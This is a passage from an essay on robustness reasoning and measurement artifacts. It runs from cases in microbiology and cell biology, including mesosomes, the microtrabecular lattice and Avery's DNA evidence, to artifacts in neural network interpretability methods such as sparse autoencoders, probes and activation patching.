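Whether two methods meet these conditions depends on the hypothesis being tested. A light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent regardless of their use. But in Skaer's experiment, they were good independent tests of whether the dots were in the prepared platelet, and much less independent as tests of whether the dots had been in the living one.

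Stegenga and Menon draw the problem as a diagram with arrows from the hypothesis to each result. If a doubtful assumption also has arrows to both results, it can make them agree even when the hypothesis is false. They call such an assumption an inferential bottleneck, and give the mesosome as an example. Fitz-James used several fixation techniques and both light and electron microscopes, but according to Stegenga and Menon his evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. They also mention that he claimed to have seen mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. That observation is hard to explain by the same bottleneck, since living cells have not been chemically fixed. It was still weak evidence, because a light microscope cannot resolve the membranes that were supposed to make up the organelle, and a stain can disturb a living cell.

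A bottleneck does not make the conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that genes might be made of DNA. They studied a substance from dead, virulent bacteria that could make harmless ones virulent, and offered six kinds of evidence that it was DNA:

- Its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it.
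- An enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
- It moved through an electric field as DNA does.
- It had the molecular weight expected of DNA.

The critics replied that all six tests used material isolated and purified in the same way. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and a trace of protein might have been the active ingredient. Stegenga and Menon regard the argument from the six tests as a clear case of pseudo-robustness, even though biologists now accept its conclusion. The critics were right that six tests on material purified in one way gave much weaker evidence than six independent tests. Their objection was a reason to purify the material differently, but it did not support the view that genes are protein.

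Ontic independence does not guarantee that agreement helps, either. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla. A detective finds a blond hair and type A blood that are certainly the murderer's. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood; for the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%, even though the hair and blood tests have nothing in common.

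Stegenga and Menon admit that their cases are contrived and do not suggest that such structures are common. They also think that even conditional probabilistic independence guarantees less than many philosophers want. It ensures that a second result adds some support, but not that the total support is enough to justify believing in an unobservable structure.

A researcher must also know that the four conditions hold. Stegenga and Menon accept that methods nearly always share some background theory, but think this is harmless if the theory, like wave optics, is so well established that we can treat it as certain. In 1965, however, many bacteriologists would have said the same about the reliability of osmium fixation. Until somebody tests a shared assumption, researchers cannot tell whether it is secure or only seems so.

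One way to deal with this uncertainty is to ask what evidence would remain if an assumption failed. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. A second test can make that claim more secure by supporting an assumption about the first test, or by providing backup evidence in case that assumption fails. In the invented example, suppose the microscopist learns that fixation would certainly create the bag in a cell that lacked it. The four fixed preparations would then give no support, but one unfixed preparation that had shown the bag would still have a likelihood ratio of 18.

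### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that probabilistic independence doesn't explain what makes a second method useful. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water and at first thought the motion was peculiar to that pollen. He then saw it in other pollens, which ruled out that explanation. Later he saw it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. After other experimenters had changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, Perrin concluded that the motion came from unseen movements within the liquid.

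Brown's experiments were far from independent. Experiments with different pollens shared the water, the container and nearly everything else, so anything wrong with one was probably wrong with the others. They also fail condition 4, because if the motion came from something in pollen, seeing it in one kind would make it much more likely in the next. Testing a second pollen was still useful because it ruled out one explanation that the first experiment had left open.

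Schupbach therefore proposes that a new method adds to the evidence when it can discriminate between the hypothesis and a rival that earlier methods had not ruled out. The new method should almost certainly give the same result if the hypothesis is true, and almost certainly fail to if the rival is true. His earlier paper, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, traces the approach to Paul Horwich's idea that varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates competing hypotheses.

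Bacteriologists could have assessed each new picture of a mesosome this way. Sectioning a second cell helped to rule out a scratch or a speck of dirt. Replacing osmium with glutaraldehyde tested whether the mesosome came from a reaction peculiar to osmium. Freeze-fracture of chemically fixed cells helped to rule out the later steps of the conventional route, such as embedding and staining. None of these comparisons tested whether chemical fixation, with either reagent, folds the membrane of a dying cell, so more comparisons of the same kinds could add little. Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells could test that explanation, which became more credible when the method revealed few mesosomes.

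Frozen sections could then distinguish Higgins and Daneo-Moore's explanation, that the crack misses mesosomes, from the view that unfixed cells have none. Schupbach's account thus applies to both halves of the dispute, although the result to be explained changed from the presence of mesosomes to their absence.

We can also use his account to reinterpret the invented numbers. After the four fixed preparations, the probability that the bag is real is 81.4%, and the probability that fixation created it is 18.6%. The chance that four separate accidents produced the pictures is only about one in 150,000. Almost all the remaining doubt therefore comes from the rival hypothesis that fixation created the bag, which another fixed preparation cannot rule out. If the unfixed preparation shows the bag, the probability of that rival falls to about 1%. Schupbach shows that, when the rival and the hypothesis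 cannot both be true, the support gained by ruling out the rival depends on how plausible it was to begin with and how well it explained the earlier results, so ruling out a far-fetched rival adds very little.

A rival explanation can also be compatible with the hypothesis. A bacterium might contain a small real fold that fixation enlarges into a bag. Schupbach allows for this by counting two explanations as competitors if accepting one removes the reason the evidence gave us to accept the other. In a case like this, though, asking how large the fold was before fixation may be more useful than asking whether the bag is "real".

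Schupbach's condition is stricter than it needs to be for a positive result, and matters more for a negative one. An unfixed method that misses 60% of real bags fails the condition, because a real bag would probably not appear. But the table above shows that finding the bag with such a method still removes much of the doubt.

The disagreement with Stegenga and Menon is smaller than it first seems. Stegenga and Menon agree that false agreement may have a common explanation, but point out that their four conditions need only guarantee added support, not describe every useful comparison. The calculation is consistent with both views. It uses probabilities throughout and gets the right answer by dividing "the bag is not real" into particular ways that could be true.

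Schupbach's account is more useful for planning an experiment because it directs attention to a specific rival explanation, but the researcher must already have thought of that rival. A bacteriologist in 1965 could have ruled out every rival explanation then under discussion using fixed cells. This is a reason to try a very different preparation even without a rival in mind.

### Models that agree

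Schupbach intended his account to cover mathematical models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that it fits some experimental cases, including Brownian motion, but argues that it fails for a large class of models.

Her main example comes from the philosopher Eric Winsberg. Suppose a climate model implies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2 °C. Clouds are too small for the model's grid, so the modellers represent them with approximate formulas. A critic might say those formulas produced the result. Winsberg thinks that getting the same result from a second model with different cloud formulas helps rule out this explanation.

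Harris replies that a fact about the climate cannot by itself explain what happens in a model. To explain the agreement, we need the hypothesis that the warming will exceed 2 °C and that both models are adequate for finding this out, and not just by luck. But the two models use incompatible cloud formulas. If a researcher thinks the incompatibility matters, at most one model can be adequate, so the hypothesis has a probability of zero. If the researcher thinks it does not matter, the models were bound to agree, so no rival hypothesis predicts that they would disagree. Schupbach's condition fails in both cases, and Harris adds that being unsure which case holds does not help.

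She illustrates the two possibilities with witnesses to a murder. In one room, at most one person saw the crime. If several people there name the same suspect without colluding, the detective should become more confident, because the real witness is increasingly likely to be among them. They cannot all have seen the crime, so the added confidence does not come from explaining why they agree. In another room, either everybody saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer, so asking a second person adds nothing. The invented fixed preparations resemble this second room, because once one has shown the bag, the others probably will too, whether or not it is real.

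Harris's argument about the unsure researcher is open to question. Such a researcher can give some probability to the hypothesis that both models are adequate and the choice of cloud formulas makes no difference, and some to the rival hypothesis that the result depends on the first set of formulas. The first hypothesis predicts that the second model will agree and the rival predicts that it won't, which seems to be all that Schupbach requires. Harris's point that the hypothesis must include the adequacy of the models is more secure. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* likewise finds that similar rules apply to models and experiments, but that agreement among models supports a claim about the world only if something connects their results to empirical evidence.

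The criticism does little to weaken the comparison of fixed and unfixed cells, because a mesosome in a bacterium can be one of the causes of its own image. Still, a real mesosome explains an image of one only if the preparation would show it.

### When methods disagree

All these accounts are easiest to apply when results agree. Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that results usually disagree, and that robustness then gives researchers no guidance. He distinguishes two kinds of discordant evidence. Results are inconsistent when one supports a claim and another supports its denial. They are incongruous when they concern such different things that researchers need further assumptions even to compare them.

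His example is the evidence, at the time he wrote, on how influenza spreads between people. Doctors mostly believed it spread by contact, including large droplets that travel short distances. Outbreaks did not show the long-range pattern of known airborne diseases, and staff seldom caught influenza unless they had cared closely for a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also be airborne. They cited mathematical models of sneezes, an outbreak among passengers on a grounded aeroplane, and experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters. Animal studies gave mixed results.

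The answer mattered because hospitals had to choose masks. Surgical masks were cheap and would be enough for contact transmission, but airborne transmission would require air-filtering masks, which cost more and need individual fitting. In 2007 the British Department of Health wrote that the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact. Stegenga objects that its guideline did not say how the evidence was weighed. There was no agreed way to weigh an aeroplane outbreak against years of clinical experience.

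He concludes that in such cases robustness is "worse than useless", because having several kinds of evidence creates the problem. His claim that discordance is more common than agreement is plausible, and he is probably right that philosophers overlook it because they tend to study successful episodes. However, he supports the claim with one example, which he offers as an illustration, not a survey.

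*Robust and Discordant Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga that draws on clinical research, argues that robustness still has a role as an aim of inquiry. Researchers can use discordant results to decide what to investigate next, even if those results do not yet show what to believe. Mesosome research fits this view, since Higgins and Daneo-Moore made their counts because fixed and unfixed cells had given different results.

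In the invented example, two microscopists who weight the methods differently could reach 32% and 73% from the same five pictures, because one thinks the unfixed method misses 10% of real bags and the other thinks it misses 60%. They can make progress without a general theory of how to combine evidence if they estimate the miss rate, for instance by using the method on a similar fold of membrane known to be present. Until then, they can report both figures and the miss rate each one assumes. It also helps if each of them writes down, before the next experiment, which result would change their mind, because otherwise a microscopist can always propose a higher miss rate after an unwelcome result.

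This works less well when the evidence is incongruous. Doctors and virologists had no single error rate they could measure to reconcile a model of sneezes with a pattern of outbreaks. Stegenga adds, following Nancy Cartwright, that the most rigorous evidence may not be the most relevant. For example, the experiments on *Methanobacterium* are very good evidence about that microbe, but how relevant they are to the species at the centre of the dispute is a matter of judgement.

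### The microtrabecular lattice

The microtrabecular lattice, another disputed structure from the same period, passed the test that the mesosome failed. The cell biologist Keith Porter had suspected since the 1950s that the apparently empty parts of a cell contain a scaffold. In the 1970s he used a high-voltage electron microscope, whose beam can pass through a whole cultured cell, so he did not need to embed the cell in resin and slice it. Wolosewick and Porter (1979), in *Microtrabecular lattice of the cytoplasmic ground substance. Artifact or reality*, concluded that a fine mesh organises the cell's contents. They described an irregular three-dimensional lattice of strands, 3 to 6 nanometres thick, that joined the organelles to one another. To prepare the cells, they fixed them with glutaraldehyde and osmium, replaced the water with alcohol or acetone, and dried them by the critical-point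 method, which avoids damage from a receding liquid surface. In 1981 *The Ground Substance of the Living Cell*, published in Scientific American, presented the lattice as a system of filaments that support and move the organelles.

Wolosewick and Porter took seriously the possibility that the lattice was an artifact. They reported that it survived both chemical and non-chemical fixation, though long exposure to osmium could alter it. Freeze-drying also seemed reliable. *Microtrabecular structure of the axoplasmic matrix* described a similar lattice inside nerve fibres and argued that aldehyde fixatives had not created it, because it was still visible after rapid freezing and freeze-substitution.

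Ordinary thin sections, however, showed only wispy fragments in the same regions, which looked more like a condensed protein solution than a connected mesh. Wolosewick and Porter attributed the difference partly to the resin, which scatters electrons and could hide fine strands. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had a similar explanation for why freeze-fracture showed so few mesosomes. Both explanations assume that the method that failed to show the structure often misses it. Wolosewick and Porter's suggestion was reasonable, and it had some support because thick sections viewed at high voltage did show a lattice.

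Most cell biologists nevertheless came to regard the lattice as an artifact of preparation. One likely reason it survived so many changes of method is that critical-point drying, freeze-drying and freeze-substitution all remove water from the cell. As the water leaves, some of the cell's abundant dissolved protein could collect into threads and stick to whatever is nearby. Finding the lattice after rapid freezing and freeze-substitution would rule out the explanation that aldehydes create it at room temperature, but not the explanation that removing water creates it. Imaging a cell kept frozen, with its water in place, would be a better test.

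The earlier calculation would have made the same mistake here. It gave a 99% probability that the structure was real when an unfixed preparation showed it, because it assumed that only fixation could mislead several preparations together. Suppose drying has a probability of 0.1, an invented figure, of creating a false structure in all five preparations. The chance of five false pictures is then about 0.107, compared with 0.59 for five true ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 79 to about 5.5, and the probability falls to 85%. Leaving out the fixative is a strong test of a structure only if fixation is the main process that could have created it artificially.

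Clegg (2010), in *Revisiting the microtrabecular lattice*, acknowledges that most cell biologists considered the lattice an artifact, but argues that something like it may well exist in a much more dynamic form than the micrographs suggest. If so, Porter was right that the space between organelles is organised, but the fixed mesh in his pictures was partly a product of how he prepared the cells. Repeating those pictures with other drying methods could not separate the real organisation from the artifact, because each method would stop the movement and remove the water.

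## Interpretability results produced by the method

Wolosewick and Porter's lattice probably kept appearing as methods changed because every method removed the water. Neural networks can be studied without any such treatment. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Researchers can record every activation exactly, as often as they like, which leaves little room for artifacts of preparation or imaging. But a single word can produce thousands of activations in one layer, so the results depend almost entirely on how researchers analyze them, and most artifacts arise in that analysis.

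A feature that a method reports may be an artifact, meaning that nothing in the network corresponds to it. It may be unstable, so that repeating the analysis from a different random starting point does not find it again. It may also be one of several incompatible descriptions that fit the network equally well. None of these failures implies the others. For example, a method that finds different real features each time gives unstable results without producing any artifacts. An artifact can also be stable, as mesosomes were while microscopists kept using the same fixatives.

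### From activations to a feature

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. To look for sentiment, the researcher might record the activations x for a thousand film reviews, label each review positive or negative, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is above zero for the positive reviews and below zero for the negative ones. If the probe also classifies new reviews correctly, the researcher reports that the network represents sentiment along the direction w.

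Fitting a linear probe can itself create that direction. With 2,000 activations per review and only 1,000 reviews, the probe has more weights than labels to match, so it can almost always fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. Testing the probe on new reviews reveals this error. Even a probe that succeeds on new reviews shows only that information about sentiment is present, not that the network uses it. Activations carry a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn to work out the sentiment from those words even if the network itself does not use the sentiment.

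A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = f(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are tables of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and f makes most entries of z zero and none of them negative. Each entry of z has its own column in D, which is a direction in the space of activations. The approximation x̂ is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how active its entry is, plus the constants b. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

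loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of z, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active and makes the reconstruction worse. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which an entry is most active and gives the entry a name, which becomes the claimed feature.

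Neither term depends on what the network does with its activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* how this can produce a misleading feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active entries to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one.

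If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the activation is their sum, the six-entry dictionary has ‖z‖₁ = 1 + 1 = 2. The sum has length √2, so the nine-entry dictionary has ‖z‖₁ = √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the nine-entry one has the lower loss because its ‖z‖₁ is smaller. If the dictionary has enough entries, training will tend to produce a "blue square" entry even though the network represents blue and square separately.

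Activation patching tests whether part of a network's activity affects its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as expected if those activations carry the feature being studied. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention and compares a network with a proposed algorithm by making the same swap in both. In one of its examples, a network answers every ordinary input correctly but gives wrong answers after a swap, which shows that it does not carry out the algorithm in the proposed way.

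The network may spread a feature over many activations, so researchers often use a program to search for a direction that gives the desired output when swapped. The search can find a direction that works only because of the swap.

### Saliency maps and a neuron in BERT

Some of the best-known warnings came from older methods such as saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map should change when the network's weights change, since the weights hold everything the network has learned. They replaced the weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or in all layers, and compared the maps before and after.

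According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, two popular techniques, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are insensitive to the network's weights. A second test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network mostly reflects the image and how the technique processes it, so it is an artifact if someone reads it as showing what the network learned.

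However, the test has a weakness. Many photographs contain one obvious object, which a map could highlight for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random network. The earlier failure therefore came partly from the choice of images, but it is still a problem for anyone who relied on maps of ordinary photographs.

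The choice of text can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They chose a neuron in its final layer and looked at which sentences from a large dataset activated it most. The neuron seemed to have a clear meaning based on these sentences, but this meaning did not carry over to other datasets. Linear combinations of neurons had the same problem.

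The researchers traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space, and partly to common text collections each covering only a small part of possible English. If a neuron responds to a wide, untidy mix of sentences, a narrow collection may contain only one part of that mix. The neuron's activity is real and repeatable, but the simple concept it seems to represent is an artifact of the sample.

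### A patch that switches on an idle unit

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that activation patching can also mislead, although it seems safer because it changes the network's output. The illusion requires both a direction whose activity varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and a dormant direction that would affect the output but does not normally vary.

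A tiny network with three hidden units is enough to reproduce the effect. Its input is a number n. The first and third units copy the number, and the second is always zero:

hidden units = (n, 0, n)

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The output is always n, and it comes entirely from the third unit. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, and patches the direction that lies halfway between the first unit and the second. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in one run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. The part of each that lies along the chosen direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 0). Replacing the one with the other gives

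(1, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

After the patch, the network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5. This is an artifact of the intervention, though a researcher could take it as evidence that the network stores the number along this direction. The patch took information from the first unit, which nothing depends on, and sent it through the second, which never varies unless the patch changes it.

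Makelov and colleagues also connected the illusion to research on how language models recall facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search for such directions, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a researcher who used it as a test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method, but credit the original paper with advancing the field.

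The three-unit network supports the basic warning, because the successful patch there is misleading. It does not show how often a search through a real language model finds a misleading patch. In the small network, the better evidence of an artifact is that the second unit took a value it never takes in normal operation. Finding that part of a direction has no influence on the output is not enough, since a direction that describes a real feature well may also include activity that later layers ignore.

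Giving the search more freedom makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) dropped the requirement that a feature be a direction, and let the map between a network and a proposed algorithm be a neural network itself. Sufficiently complex maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to every network tested, including networks that could not do the task. For those networks, the algorithm must be largely in the map, which makes the match one of the clearest artifacts in the literature. With linear maps, the match improved at about the rate that the network learned the task, and came close to perfect only when the network was fully trained. If a network represents the feature linearly, a good linear match is therefore more informative than a good match by a complex map.

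### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has many similar results, since saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

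*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of this problem in sparse autoencoders. The researchers used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model size, they trained autoencoders on the normal model, on the model before any training, and on versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token (a word or piece of a word), so that the same token gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

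They then had another language model describe 100 entries from each autoencoder, using the texts that activated them. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which marked tokens activated the entry. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that found differences. In one-layer networks, such scores separated trained from random, and in chess-playing networks, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained ones.

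In the trained models, entries in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, entries usually responded to one or a few tokens, and this did not change much with depth.

A plausible explanation is that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves some of that structure. If an activation x is the sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives the sum of the same few directions, each multiplied by W. An autoencoder could then find an entry for the word "Tuesday" in an untrained network. The entry would be accurate, because the activations do differ when the word is present, but the conclusion that training produced this difference would be an artifact. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score cannot establish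 that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time.

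When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of sparse autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another kind, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200 features while reproducing about 67% of the variation.

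Most entries in that BatchTopK dictionary matched none of the features the researchers had planted, unless a great many entries were duplicates. This is direct evidence of artifacts, because the true features were known. The success of TopK shows that such artifacts are not inevitable. Heap and colleagues also recovered planted features almost perfectly in their own toy problem when they set the sparsity penalty within the right range.

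Using real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders that were only partly trainable with fully trained ones. One test measured how well a researcher could edit a single fact through the autoencoder's dictionary. For example, after the researcher swaps entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model should give Japan as the city's country but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

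| Autoencoder | What stayed random | Variation reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions, which could move a limited distance | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | 60% | 0.63 |

The figures for variation come from JumpReLU autoencoders and the editing scores from BatchTopK autoencoders. On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. In a probing test that allowed only the best entry for each concept, the frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

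The results are less damaging than the word "random" suggests, because the version that came closest to full training, the soft-frozen one, still had plenty of room to learn. It had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. At that limit, a direction of length 1 can still have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. That is large for this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions also learned something, since each trained the half that was not frozen, but they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

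The experiment shows that good scores on the usual tests are too easy to get. A researcher might treat reconstruction, description, probing and editing as four independent confirmations of a feature. If a dictionary with directions close to random does well on all four, their agreement is at least partly pseudo-robustness. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

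### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers that depend on a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, changing only the seed. Each had a dictionary of about 33,000 entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired every entry in one dictionary with one in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

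An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of entries qualified. For an autoencoder with 131,000 entries on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared entries still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. This instability does not show that the entry is an artifact, because a network may contain more describable patterns than any one dictionary has room for.

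Paulo and Belrose also found a case of apparent agreement with a shared cause. Other researchers had used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that all its autoencoders had started from the same seed, and they think the successful matches probably depended on this.

Autoencoders trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features when the dictionaries were larger, and a larger fraction when training was longer. Those with the λ‖z‖₁ penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones. However, a penalty that favours "blue square" will favour it from every seed, so stability across seeds does not rule out an artifact of the loss.

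Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear across runs. The average was about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions, and the dictionaries were half the size.

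Removing a set of stable features from the reconstruction damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to surface details, such as a fragment of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. For example, three directions in a plane, each 120° from the others, can be combined with non-negative coefficients to reach any point in the plane. If we rotate all three by 60°, they can still do so, and if the data are spread evenly around the plane, the loss is the same. Yet the closest directions in the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a researcher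 who required at least 0.7 for a match would report that the two dictionaries had no features in common.

In such a case, the instability arises because several descriptions are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data, where features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. They caution that this does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. About 8% remained unstable even after training on ten billion tokens.

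They also report that most of the stable features disappeared on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automated descriptions could still score well. This supports the method, because reappearance distinguished the trained network from the random one and the descriptions would not have done so reliably. The stable features still may not be the units in which GPT-2 computes. Removing an entry shows how much information it carried, and a "blue square" entry could carry a great deal without being such a unit.

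More training data improves feature stability more than it improves the usual scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes. In one configuration on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. A researcher who stopped when the scores levelled off would have had a dictionary almost entirely different from the one produced by more data. The 29% is less alarming given that Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features after identical training.

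Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually recover the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both autoencoders must minimise the same loss, the average loss on each sample must approach its true value, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features in some order. Rotating the three directions in the plane breaks the last condition, however much data there is. Training may also fail to reach the best solution, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between seeds.

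### Several descriptions of one network

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction when the smaller one had nothing similar, because it had missed that information. Entries that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice, but they could replace the entries they resembled.

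Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square". To split such entries into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The parts of an entry for Einstein included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

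The Einstein entry and the parts it splits into are useful descriptions at different levels of detail, and the split does not make the entry an artifact. A network with a separate representation of Einstein might well place it near "scientist" and "Germany", since the three often matter in the same sentences, and the second autoencoder would then split it in the same way. We cannot determine from the dictionary's geometry whether the network uses the whole or only the parts.

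The descriptions can also contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds. The two methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

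Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found many that did so without error, and several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit computed. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the patching test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

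The results were stable because the network stayed the same and the researchers had listed every candidate. Some of the explanations may be artifacts, but the researchers could not tell which by the criteria they used. The network is also an extreme case, because XOR has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many candidates, but it also contains far more circuits that might match, too many for anyone to check.

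Méloux and colleagues consider whether the ambiguity matters. Several explanations may work equally well if researchers only want to predict or control what a network does. Researchers who want to know which algorithm the network runs cannot identify it from a perfect score on the current criteria.

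## Tests for telling a network's features from the method's

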